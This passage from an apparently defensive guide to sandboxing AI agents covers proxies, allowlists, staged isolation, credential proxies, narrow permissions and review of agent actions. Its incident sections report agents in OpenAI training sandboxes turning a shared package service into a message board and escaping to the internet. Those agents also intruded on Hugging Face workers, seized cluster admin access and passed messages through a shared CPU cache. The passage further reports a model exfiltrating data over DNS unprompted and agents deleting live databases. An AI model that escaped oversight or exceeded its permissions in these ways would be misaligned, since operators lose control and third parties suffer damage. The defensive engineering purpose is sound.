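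Anthropic added a second proxy that intercepts and reads traffic to its API. When a Cowork virtual machine starts, it receives a token for that session, and the proxy passes only requests that carry this token. So it rejects requests with an attacker's key, even though Anthropic's servers would accept that key. It also blocks request headers that could make the servers fetch material from elsewhere.

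The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. If the agent's code gained administrator rights in the virtual machine, it might be able to tamper with the proxy, which would be much harder if the proxy ran on the host. Anthropic says that only two of the six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine are enforced outside the guest kernel and would survive such a takeover.

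### An allowlist entry grants every function at that domain

After the Cowork attack, Anthropic came to see an allowlist as a grant of capabilities rather than a filter on destinations, because an agent can use every function at an approved domain. Approving `api.anthropic.com` so that Cowork could call a model had also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

Many common allowlist entries grant more than the task needs. A developer may approve `github.com` so that an agent can download code, but anyone can open an account there and receive uploads. An earlier version of Docker's *Local policy* says the "Balanced" preset allows `*.blob.core.windows.net`, Microsoft's cloud storage. Each customer's storage has its own name under that domain, so the wildcard also covers storage an attacker rents. Codex's preset for common software dependencies contains about 70 domains, including several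 public code-hosting sites.

These presets save developers a lot of work. OpenAI notes that finding the right domains can take trial and error, and an agent that can't install a package may be useless. But for each allowed domain, the designer should ask whether a stranger could receive data there and whether the proxy can tell the stranger's account from the user's. If the agent only downloads from a site, blocking requests that submit data removes the easiest way to upload files.

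The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* describes a provisional method for adding allowed domains. Staff start with the Balanced preset and list each project's extra domains in a file stored with its code. A colleague then sees every new domain during review, whereas one added only on an engineer's laptop might go unnoticed. The reviewer still has to consider what the domain lets the agent do, which can be easy to forget when the name is familiar.

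Logs are unlikely to reveal this kind of leak. Anthropic says that when hostile text steers an agent into sending data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request.

### Limits on the amount of data

A designer can also cap how much data leaves the sandbox. If each of the online shop's 40,000 customer records takes up 5 kilobytes, the whole database is 200 megabytes. With a cap of one megabyte a day at the proxy, copying the database out would take 200 days, or perhaps 40 if the agent compresses it well. An owner who notices the leak after one day has lost at most 200 uncompressed records, or 0.5% of the total.

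Suppose the agent can read a 40-byte key to the shop's cloud account. One day's allowance is enough to send 25,000 copies of it. Only a cap below 40 bytes would keep the key in, and that would block normal work, since an ordinary web request often takes several hundred bytes. If the key also opens the database, the attacker can download all 200 megabytes directly from the cloud provider, bypassing the sandbox's proxy.

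The cap is also weaker for records than the percentage suggests, because the agent can choose which 200 to send. It must also apply to all the sandboxes together, since twenty sandboxes with an allowance of one megabyte each could copy out the uncompressed database in ten days. A volume limit can slow the theft of large collections, but the agent must not have access to short secrets.

### Separating untrusted material from the network

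Many tasks need both a network connection and untrusted material, but not necessarily in the same sandbox. The designer can divide such a task into stages with different permissions.

Codex's cloud service makes this division by running the work in two stages. OpenAI first runs a setup script, which has internet access and any secrets needed to install the project's dependencies. It then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work offline by default. A hostile package could still steal the secrets during setup. But an agent that later reads a malicious instruction in the code doesn't have the secrets, and it can't send data out unless the user has turned internet access back on.

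Stages can also run side by side. Suppose the web shop's developer wants a summary of 50 bug reports that customers have posted on a public website:

1. An ordinary download program fetches the reports. It can reach that website but can't read any private files.
2. The agent reads the reports and writes a summary. Its commands have no network access, and the harness outside the sandbox calls the model.
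3. An ordinary program posts the summary to one fixed page. It treats the summary as text and doesn't follow any instructions in it.

A malicious report can influence the agent only in the second stage. If the agent has no private data there, the worst permitted action is to write a false or abusive summary, which the third stage would publish. If the agent can read the customer database, it can put customers' details in the summary, and the third stage would publish those too.

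*Sandlock* can enforce such divisions on Linux. Each stage is a separate group of processes with its own limits on files, network access and resources. A kernel pipe carries the output of one stage to the next. In the paper's example, the first stage reads a private data file and the second converts its text to capitals. Code that took over the second stage would receive the text but couldn't open the folder it came from.

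When a policy restricts only TCP ports, Sandlock enforces it with kernel rules, which add no delay to each message. Its supervisor, a trusted process outside the sandbox, handles rules for particular hosts, web requests or other protocols. In a test with 256-byte messages between two sandboxed programs, the median time for a message and its reply rose from 20 microseconds without a sandbox to 55 with Sandlock. The slowest 1% took at least 114 microseconds, compared with 33 without a sandbox. Docker's median was 19 microseconds, because the kernel carries its traffic once the connection is open. An extra 35 microseconds hardly affects an agent that waits between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds for a model's reply, since 100 messages and their replies add only 3.5 milliseconds. The delay would matter more for a program that exchanges millions of small messages.

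Sandlock also passed all ten checks that its developers ran on its limits. It refused a connection to an unapproved host, allowed one to an approved host, and stopped one stage from reading a private folder that another stage could read. The checks don't show how well Sandlock would resist a skilled attacker.

Sandlock can also tighten the rules during a run. Installing packages needs a network connection, but running the project's tests afterwards may not, so the supervisor can cut off the network when the test program starts. Hostile code can rename a program, so the designer should use the program's name only as a cue to tighten the limits and not rely on it to keep hostile code out.

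*Sandlock* acknowledges two weaknesses in the staged approach. The approach limits what each stage can do but not what passes through the pipe, so a hijacked stage can still send misleading text to the next one. It also enforces whatever division the designer chooses, even a bad one. Some tasks are hard to divide. An agent that debugs a live web service has to read each reply before it decides what to send next, so it needs both a connection and access to untrusted text. The designer can give that agent a copy of the code without secrets and let it send the service only the requests the work requires.

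## Isolating the services that sandboxes share

An agent without internet access may still need software packages and web pages, and its harness needs replies from a model. Operators who run many sandboxes meet these needs with shared services, which are systems that several sandboxes can reach. Sharing one package mirror among a thousand sandboxes is cheaper than running a separate mirror for each, and safer than connecting each sandbox to the internet.

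A shared service can undo a sandbox's separation from the internet and from other sandboxes. If the service can connect to the internet, an agent that gains control of it can connect too. If one sandbox can change something in the service that another sandbox can see, the two can communicate even though the network blocks direct connections between them.

| Service | What an offline agent needs it for | Possible route to the internet | Possible route to another sandbox |
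|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Installing software | The mirror downloads missing packages from public collections | One agent stores a file that another downloads |
| Web cache | Reading web pages | The cache fetches pages it hasn't saved | One agent's requests change what the cache holds |
| Model gateway, a proxy that relays calls to a model | Getting the model's next reply | The gateway has to reach the model's provider | Several runs can read the same logs or saved replies |
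| Tool server, a program that connects agents to other software | Looking up a database record or filing a bug report | The server calls an outside company's service | Agents read and write the same records |

If sandboxes can communicate, an escape route that few runs would find on their own can spread to many. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,000 runs has a 0.1% chance of finding a way onto the internet. On average, one run will find it. Only that run gets out if the runs are isolated from each other, but if it can leave a note in a shared service, every run that reads the note can use the same route.

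### One package service at OpenAI

This happened at OpenAI between May and July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company trained and tested its models in sandboxes, many of which had no direct internet access. To let agents install software, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog package service that could download from the internet. Many sandboxes could reach it with the same credential, which let them store files as well as fetch them.

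On 12 May, an agent needed a file that its sandbox didn't contain, so it left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. The shared credential allowed this, so they didn't have to exploit a flaw. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet through it, relying partly on information from the board.

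In late June, agents gained administrator control of the service, and by 4 July their heavy use had made it unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new sandboxes, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. Less than two days after the rebuilt service went online, agents were on the internet again, and they soon had a new message board. Despite these changes, agents in many sandboxes could still reach a service with its own internet connection and leave information there that others could read.

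By then the agents were taking a hacking test, and they searched for the answers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products. It stopped using the research model that had done most of the damage. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

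On 9 July, before the intrusion at Hugging Face, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection as designed, but they allowed access to the package service, and the agent then got out through it.

The service also carried information from one run to later ones. On 19 July, agents powered by a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a publicly readable part of the service's storage, and used it to regain administrator access. Another agent had replaced a trusted container image in the service's store with its own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other sandbox ran that image, but any sandbox that did would have run the agent's code.

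### The changes to OpenAI's architecture

OpenAI first responded on 20 July by requiring every workload in the affected research environment to run in a microVM and initially denying them all outbound network access. It then removed the package service from that environment. In its longer-term plan, OpenAI assumes that an agent may take over any single workload, service or server, and aims to confine the damage to that component.

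**Virtual machines.** OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Ordinary containers proved too weak on 19 July, when agents escaped the package service's container through a recently published flaw in the kernel it shared with the server, took over the server and moved on to the rest of the cluster. A virtual machine would have put another boundary in their way, but it would not have closed the route to Hugging Face, which used a network connection that the operator had approved.

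Two layers of controls restrict network access, one at the sandbox and the other in the surrounding cluster. If an agent takes over the server that runs its sandbox, it may be able to switch off the inner controls, but gateways and firewalls elsewhere should still refuse its connections. The layers are independent only if they don't share an exception. If both allow traffic to the same vulnerable package service, an agent can get past both by exploiting one flaw in that service.

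**Limits that workloads cannot change.** Agents that had gained cloud credentials on 19 July created public load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to the machines behind them. This may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure. OpenAI has since blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers, and it is adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from altering their own network boundaries. An operator can apply the same idea by denying permission to edit firewall rules to any account that runs sandboxes or the services they use.

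OpenAI no longer lets its high-risk workloads reach the internet, directly or through another system. They can use only a cache of web content. OpenAI decides case by case whether other research workloads may fetch live pages. The restriction matters because the old web cache passed on other kinds of requests as well as page requests, and in May agents used it to create projects on Hugging Face with credentials they had found online. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion.

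OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. It has also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when it doesn't need them. The aim, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is that taking over one workload or supporting service should not by itself give an agent access to the internet or to other internal networks.

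These changes caused major delays. On 18 August many workloads were still waiting to move to the new environment, and at the end of the month OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

### Progress since August

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, announced stronger containment and the resumption of frontier training. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported the most visible change. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) gave a fuller account in *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026).

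| Change | State in August 2026 | State in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines | Mandatory for high-risk or untrusted code | In use, with a restricted container inside each light virtual machine |
| Two network layers | Partly in place | Firewalls and identity controls surround the physical servers |
| Saved web content | The only web access for high-risk work | All reinforcement learning of frontier models uses it |
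| Shared services | Package service gone from the affected environment, work on others continuing | Connections for metrics, logs and identity checks remain |
| Limits that workloads can't change | Public load balancers blocked, other controls on the way | Identity controls restrict which cloud services a compromised server can use |

OpenAI stores and indexes a large number of real web pages beforehand, and agents practise searching and browsing on those copies.

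Removing outward routes is the least complete part. OpenAI says it can't yet cut every outside connection because it needs some to run the system. In one test, it gave agents full control of a server to see whether the outer network controls would hold without the sandbox. One agent reached the internet through the metrics service, which collects performance figures and which the firewall allowed the agent to contact. The gap was the same kind as in July, but the test doesn't measure how often an ordinary run would get out, because OpenAI gave the agents a large head start, including source code and configuration details.

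In September, the gap was in the DNS lookup service, which could still contact outside servers. An internal OpenAI model was asked to identify a person from biographical clues. When its search tool found no match, it used the lookup service to send the clues to a chatbot on the internet, though nobody had asked it to test the network. It never identified the person. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the problems it found and now monitors these routes.

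Two sandboxes can also share hardware. In another of OpenAI's tests, two agents in separate virtual machines had no network connection and no file that both could write to, but they passed messages through the processor cache of the physical machine they shared. In most of these tests, the researchers had given the agents hints. The shared cache was a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973. An operator can close this channel by putting runs that must not communicate on different physical machines, but that leaves more hardware idle and is probably worthwhile only for the most sensitive work.

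In November, OpenAI described further measures outside the sandbox. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the company monitors all internal use of models with tools.

### A procedure for a shared service

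Operators with smaller budgets than OpenAI's can apply the same ideas. Suppose the web shop now runs 20 coding agents at once, each in its own sandbox, and all of them install software from one package mirror. If agents can write to the mirror, it connects all 190 pairs of sandboxes. The shop can reduce the danger in five steps.

1. **List the service's own permissions.** The headings are the same as for an agent: what the mirror can read, change, run, contact and spend. The shop finds that its mirror can connect to any website, holds a password for the company's private code and runs on the same server as the payroll program. A flaw in the mirror could give an agent all of this, so it belongs on the list of worst permitted actions for every one of the 20 agents.

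2. **Make it read-only.** The agents need to download packages, and only the shop's staff need to add them. The mirror should therefore refuse every change that comes from a sandbox, including new folders, labels and comments, since an agent can leave a message in any of them. The shop also moves the password for the private code to the account that staff use.

3. **Give each run separate state and identity.** Each run gets its own credential, which expires when the run ends. Logs then show which run made a request, whereas a shared credential makes all 20 agents look alike. If a tool needs to save files in the package folder, the run gets its own overlay, and the shop deletes the writable layer afterwards. An agent's long-term memory needs the same attention. Anthropic warns that a hostile instruction saved there comes back each time the agent starts.

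4. **Remove the outward route.** Many mirrors fetch a missing package from the internet on request. The agent chooses the name it asks for, and that name can contain private data. The shop divides the mirror in two. A download program with internet access fetches an approved list of packages every night, and no sandbox can reach it. It copies them to a store that the sandboxes can reach but that has no internet access.

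5. **Treat the service as part of the sandbox.** The store gets its own virtual machine, away from the payroll program, with its own firewall rules and prompt security updates. Anyone who runs Artifactory, for example, should install JFrog's fixes for the flaws that OpenAI's agents found. The shop then assumes that an agent controls the store and works out the worst result again.

An agent that takes over the store could still send altered packages to the other 19 sandboxes. The shop can avoid this by putting the approved packages on a virtual disk and attaching it to each sandbox as read-only, which leaves no running package service for the agents to attack. The disk needs rebuilding whenever the approved list changes. That is a small job for 20 agents that use similar packages, but it would be a large one for a laboratory whose agents need thousands of different package collections.

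The main drawback of an offline store is that it will lack something an agent needs. In the agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, nearly a third imported new packages after the first step. A missing package can be more than a nuisance, since the message board at OpenAI began with a missing file. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent should therefore have an easy way to stop and report that it can't finish the job. The operator should also remove tasks that the sandbox makes impossible. Both measures give the agent less reason to look for a way around a network limit, but they don't replace the limit.

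### Tool servers

The same steps apply to tool servers, including those that use MCP (the Model Context Protocol). A tool server can have far more access than its short list of functions suggests. The agent may see only a "look up an order" function, while the server holds a password that can change the whole database.

Anthropic moved Claude Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine to make them easier to audit and less likely to break, and to give them access to programs on the host. It now treats a local server like any other software a user might install, and lets administrators decide which ones to enable, if any.

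The need to reach local programs is the strongest of these reasons, but it applies only to some servers. For the others, Anthropic accepted a weaker boundary in return for easier maintenance. The virtual machine still restricts code that the agent writes, but not a server on the host. That is tolerable if the server can only look up an order by its number. But a server that can run any command lets the agent do almost anything the user can, despite the virtual machine.

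An administrator can avoid choosing between the agent's virtual machine and the unprotected host by giving the server a separate sandbox. For the shop's order lookup, the procedure would lead to something like this:

- The server runs in its own container on the host and can't see the developer's home folder.
- Its database account can read the orders table and nothing else, and the server has no function that accepts arbitrary queries.
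- Each agent session starts a new copy of the server with its own credential, and the copy keeps no notes for later sessions.
- The container can connect only to the database's port.

The agent can still read every order, so the shop might also limit each session to the orders of one customer. Enforcing that limit in the database is safer than relying on the server to apply it.

Remote tool servers need more caution than local ones because someone else runs them. A company can check a local server's code and keep using that version, but a remote server's operator can change its behaviour at any time after the company approves it. Anything the agent sends to a remote server also leaves the sandbox, so the server belongs on the network allowlist even if the harness makes the connection. Anthropic continually reviews the servers in its directory. It advises treating all others as untrusted and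 testing them first with fake data, in an environment where a malicious server could do little harm.

A connector that passes every security check can still give the agent an attacker's instructions, for example in a file from a code-hosting site. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls go through proxies that can inspect the results before the model receives them, and a small, fast model can do the inspection. Anthropic favours inspecting results as they arrive, although this adds delay and misses some attacks.

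Some tools exist so that people and agents can share information. Ten agents that can write to the same bug tracker can use it to pass messages to each other, but making it read-only would defeat its purpose. The operator can instead limit each agent to writing to the issue it is working on and reading only the others it needs. An agent that reads private data should not be able to post where an agent with internet access will read, because together they can send that data out.

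## Keeping credentials out and limiting what they allow

An agent with a valid credential can do serious damage without leaving its sandbox. Suppose the web shop runs its coding agent in a well-built microVM and gives it the key to the shop's cloud account so it can publish new versions of the website. One web request with that key could delete the customer database. The proxy would let the request through because the cloud provider is on the allowlist, and the provider would carry it out because the key is valid. The list of worst permitted actions therefore has to include everything the agent's credentials allow on outside systems.

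### Three ways to give an agent access

The simplest way to give an agent a key is to put it in a settings file or an environment variable, a named value that programs receive when they start. Any program the agent runs can then read the key, print it in a log or pass it to the model, even without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all the computer's environment variables instead, and leaked live passwords.

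Most such keys work for anyone who presents them. *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US government's standards agency, adds that they usually grant broad access and are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

A short-lived token limits how long a stolen copy is useful. Lens' *Credential Bindings* describes tokens that last 60 seconds, for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines. The short lifetime doesn't restrict the agent itself, because a proxy requests each new token before the old one expires, and the agent has access for as long as the renewals continue. Even a single token would last long enough to do serious damage, since the deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 took nine seconds. The token therefore also has to be limited in what it allows, for example to a single project.

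The safest method, which OpenAI's hosted containers use, is to keep the credential outside the sandbox and have a proxy add it to the agent's requests.

| How the agent gets access | What someone can copy from the sandbox | How long the copy works |
|---|---|---|
| Key in a file or environment variable | The key | Until its owner revokes it |
| Short-lived token in the sandbox | The token | Until it expires |
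| Proxy outside the sandbox | A placeholder | It never works elsewhere |

With all three methods, the agent can do anything the credential allows while it has access.

### One request through a credential proxy

Suppose the shop's agent has fixed a bug and wants to open a pull request on GitHub, which asks the project's owners to accept its changes. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how the request gets its credential:

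1. Before the session, the developer stores her GitHub token on the host, or gives Docker a command that fetches it. On macOS and Windows, the system's own key store holds stored tokens.
2. The agent runs GitHub's command-line tool. Instead of a token, the sandbox contains a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`.
3. The request reaches the proxy on the host. The proxy finds that `api.github.com` is one of the addresses for which it has a GitHub token.
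4. The proxy writes the real token into the authorisation header, the line of a web request that carries a credential, and forwards the request.
5. GitHub checks the token and opens the pull request. The agent receives the reply but never the token.

ZenML's *Credential proxy* includes logs of a similar request to a mock wiki. The request left the sandbox without a token, the proxy added one, and the wiki returned the page.

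In Anthropic's phishing exercise, this arrangement would have kept the cloud key from the attacker, but the attacker could still have instructed the agent to use the key through the proxy.

The method works by changing a web request, so it doesn't cover every kind of connection. For example, LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy* lets direct connections to PostgreSQL databases pass through unchanged, so it can't add the database password. The designer can instead give that password to a separately sandboxed tool server, like the one for the shop's order lookup.

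Some setups can put the real credential back in the sandbox. Docker's proxy can manage the sign-in for several built-in agents, but if a user signs in to a third-party agent from inside the sandbox, the real token stays there. Docker also has an experimental mode for unusual services, in which the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key wherever it appears in a request. If the service repeats that text in its reply, the agent may receive the key. Docker recommends the ordinary method whenever it works.

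By default, a stored service credential is available to every new sandbox, so a developer who wants only one agent to use GitHub has to attach the token to that agent's sandbox. To end the agent's access, she should revoke the token at GitHub. Deleting it only from her password manager may not be enough, because the proxy keeps a fetched token for 55 minutes by default.

### A key the agent can use but not copy

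Many Git transfers and remote logins use SSH, and Docker handles these by forwarding the developer's SSH agent into the sandbox. An SSH agent is a small program on the host, unrelated to AI agents, that holds private keys and signs data with them. When a server requires proof of the developer's identity, a program in the sandbox passes the server's challenge to the SSH agent, which returns a signature that only the private key could have produced.

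With SSH agent forwarding, the private key stays on the host, so nobody can steal it from the sandbox and use it later. But Docker says forwarding is on by default and lets any process in the sandbox ask the SSH agent to authenticate or sign data. The SSH agent has no information about which signatures the task requires.

If the developer's key opens 30 repositories and the shop's live server, and the network rules allow those connections, the AI agent could change the code in all 30 and log in to the server. It could also sign its changes with her key, and her colleagues would reasonably conclude that she had made them. Deleting the sandbox ends the agent's access but doesn't undo what it has done. If the agent's account on the server can add login keys, the agent could make its access permanent within seconds.

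The developer can turn forwarding off, or load only a key that opens the one repository the agent needs. In clone mode, she can also fetch the agent's work, review it and upload it herself, so the agent needs no SSH key.

A hidden GitHub token has the same weakness. Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools* shows how to reuse the token from the developer's own GitHub login, so that the agent can open pull requests and post comments as it could on her host. This is convenient, but it gives the agent all the authority of that token, which may cover far more than one project.

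### How a token for domain names deleted a database

The deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, shows how much damage an overly broad token can allow. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, on 24 April 2026 the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the service for testing. When it ran into a problem, it decided to delete a storage volume and create a new one, but the volume belonged to the live service. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

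The agent had found the token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, says the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains. He says Railway, the hosting company, never warned that the token could also delete volumes, and that PocketOS would not have stored it if it had known.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side. Railway already offered narrower tokens, such as ones limited to a single project or environment, but its setup process didn't make the choice obvious. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Railway and Crane disagree somewhat about who was at fault, but they agree that the permission that mattered was the token's ability to delete live storage. Railway's API carried out such deletions immediately, although its website already delayed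 them by 48 hours.

According to Railway, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and the company also keeps off-site copies for disaster recovery, even for customers who haven't set up backups.

Several controls from earlier in the design would have worked differently here:

- Hiding the file from the agent would have kept it from finding the token.
- A credential proxy would have helped only if nobody had connected that token to the sandbox. If the developer had attached it for work on domains, the proxy would have added it to the deletion request too.
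- A proxy rule based on the request type and path would probably have failed, because interfaces of the kind Railway uses usually receive harmless queries and deletions at the same address.
- A token limited to the staging environment would have made Railway refuse the request, however the agent got hold of it.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) gives a less detailed account of another deletion in July 2026. An agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data. Antipov attributes the loss to the agent's unrestricted rights. If the agent's database account had lacked permission to delete anything, the same mistake would have produced an error message.

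### Narrowing what a credential allows

The designer should ask what each task needs from each outside system and create a credential that allows only that. For the web shop's coding agent, the answers might be as follows.

The agent gets a GitHub token for one repository. The token can upload code and open pull requests, but can't delete the repository or change its settings.

The shop also has to check what happens after an upload. If a deployment program publishes every change to the main version of the code, an agent that can edit that version controls the live website. If the program also holds the key to the cloud account, the agent's code could use that key. The shop should require a person to approve changes to the main version, and should test unapproved code without giving it access to the cloud key.

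A designer can find such chains by listing the credentials the agent can use, then adding every credential that those let it read, create or make another program use, and repeating until the list stops growing. The worst permitted action depends on the whole list.

**Live data.** To investigate errors, the agent needs to read some orders but never change them. In PostgreSQL, the shop can create a role, a kind of database account, and grant it one permission:

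`GRANT SELECT ON order_errors TO coding_agent;`

`SELECT` allows reading. Here `order_errors` is a view, a selection of the data that leaves out customers' names and addresses. If the role has no other permissions on the shop's tables, the database will block it from deleting an order or reading the full customer list. The shop should also limit how long each query can run, since a very large one could slow the live website.

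The agent does any work that changes records in a test database of invented customers, which the shop keeps in a separate cloud account with separate credentials. Giving the database a different name within the same account isn't enough. At PocketOS, an agent working on staging deleted a live volume. The customers are invented because the agent could leak any live data copied into the test database.

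The agent uses its own key for paid services, with a spending limit that the provider enforces. If it shared the company's main key, it could use up money that other programs need, and blocking that key would also stop those programs.

**Deletion and backups.** None of the agent's credentials can delete live data. If a job requires deletion, the agent can mark records, and a program under another account can remove them two days later. Only that other account can shorten the delay. A third account holds the backups. Its backup program reads the live database with a read-only role and stores the copies where the main account has no access, so even an agent with full control of the main account couldn't erase them. Staff should practise restoring the whole database, since backups often turn out to be incomplete.

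If 20 agents each need separate credentials for four services, somebody has to issue and revoke 80 of them. Developers under time pressure will be tempted to reuse one broad token, so narrow tokens need to be easy to set up. Railway's connector for AI tools helps by letting users choose which projects to share when they sign in, and it uses short-lived tokens that aren't stored on the user's disk. Abdelwahab's claim that the connector's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because the agent can still misuse any tool it has. A project shared with it therefore needs the same limits on deletion.

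### Whether an agent should have its own identity

When an agent contacts an outside system, it can use its user's account or an account of its own. Designers disagree about which is better.

Using the user's account is easy to set up because the company has already decided what the user can see, and the agent's access changes automatically when the user moves to another department. The agent also can't show the user anything the user isn't allowed to see. An agent that has its own account and serves many people may need access to both the payroll and the sales figures, and a salesperson could then learn a colleague's pay by asking it. Many public websites also provide accounts only for people, so an agent can't have its own account there.

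An agent rarely needs all of its user's permissions. If both use one account, no one can tell from the logs which of them deleted a file, and the company can't block the agent without locking out the user. NIST considers this especially serious for payments and health information, where an organisation may have to prove who authorised a transaction.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity tied to facts that a service can verify, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. The service would check these facts before every critical operation. The check would expose an altered or substituted agent, and the owner could revoke only that agent's identity. It wouldn't expose a prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still runs the same code and model.

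The two approaches can be combined. The agent has its own identity, the user delegates some authority to it, and a service allows an action only if it passes three tests:

allowed actions = what the user may do ∩ what this agent may do ∩ what this task needs

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets. Suppose a developer can edit or delete 12 repositories, the company never lets coding agents delete repositories, and the task concerns a single repository. The agent can then only edit that repository. The log records both the agent's name and the developer's. The set of actions the task needs is the hardest to define, because somebody has to work it out before the agent starts.

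Existing products mix the approaches. Lens forwards an agent's requests to Kubernetes under the agent's own name, with the permissions of its team and project. For sandboxes on a user's own machine, it uses the user's certificate instead. Claude Cowork's session tokens carry restricted permissions, and revoking one leaves the user's access intact. Anthropic considers the wider question open and thinks the answer may be a mix of the approaches.

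In an August 2026 post, NIST similarly argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system operating the agent. It recommends building on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. It concedes that this is harder for consumer services, since a website may be unable to distinguish an agent from the person whose password it is using.

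NIST hasn't yet turned this position into a standard for agents. In a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, it asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. A set of design tenets followed in October. The project's web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the responses and invites further comments, but NIST is still deciding the project's scope and whether to build a demonstration.

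More general guidance is further along. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. They cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens in federal cloud systems (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*).

Other bodies are working on competing designs. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares three proposals for authorising agents, two of which were developed independently but are both called AAuth. A company doesn't have to wait for one design to be settled on, because GitHub and the large cloud providers already let customers create separate accounts for programs. The web shop can give its coding agent one today and keep the developer's own login out of the sandbox.

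## Deciding who can grant exceptions

The sandbox will sometimes block legitimate work even when the web shop's agent has the right credentials. For example, the agent may need to start a test database with Docker to check a bug fix. According to Anthropic, Docker commands don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so the command has to run outside it or not at all. The user can approve the command, a second model can review it, an administrator can set a rule in advance, or the product can refuse all such requests.

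### Approval by the user

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before every edit, command or network connection. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. Users approved about 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

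Most commands are routine, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and neither figure measures mistakes. A better test is how often people refuse a dangerous command. Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers in a practice coding environment. Once per session, the research company replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had none of their own code at stake, so developers at work may be more careful, but the decline within sessions is consistent with approval fatigue.

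Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that permission requests fell by 84% in the company's own use of Claude Code after the tool gained a sandbox. At that rate, a session that used to produce 100 requests would now produce 16. The figure doesn't show whether people read those 16 more carefully.

Users also cut down on permission requests in less safe ways. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that always allows certain shell commands. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, such as Python, and so let the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

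### Review by a second model

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Since August 2026 this has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans. Anthropic describes the process:

1. Claude Code allows actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and edits inside the project, which the user can review later.
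2. For most other actions, the reviewer gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the reviewer examines the action again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides.
4. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic tried including this material, the reviewer did worse.

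A reviewer can compare an action with the user's request, which a fixed rule can't do. At Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a cloud role with full control of the account, and the reviewer blocked it.

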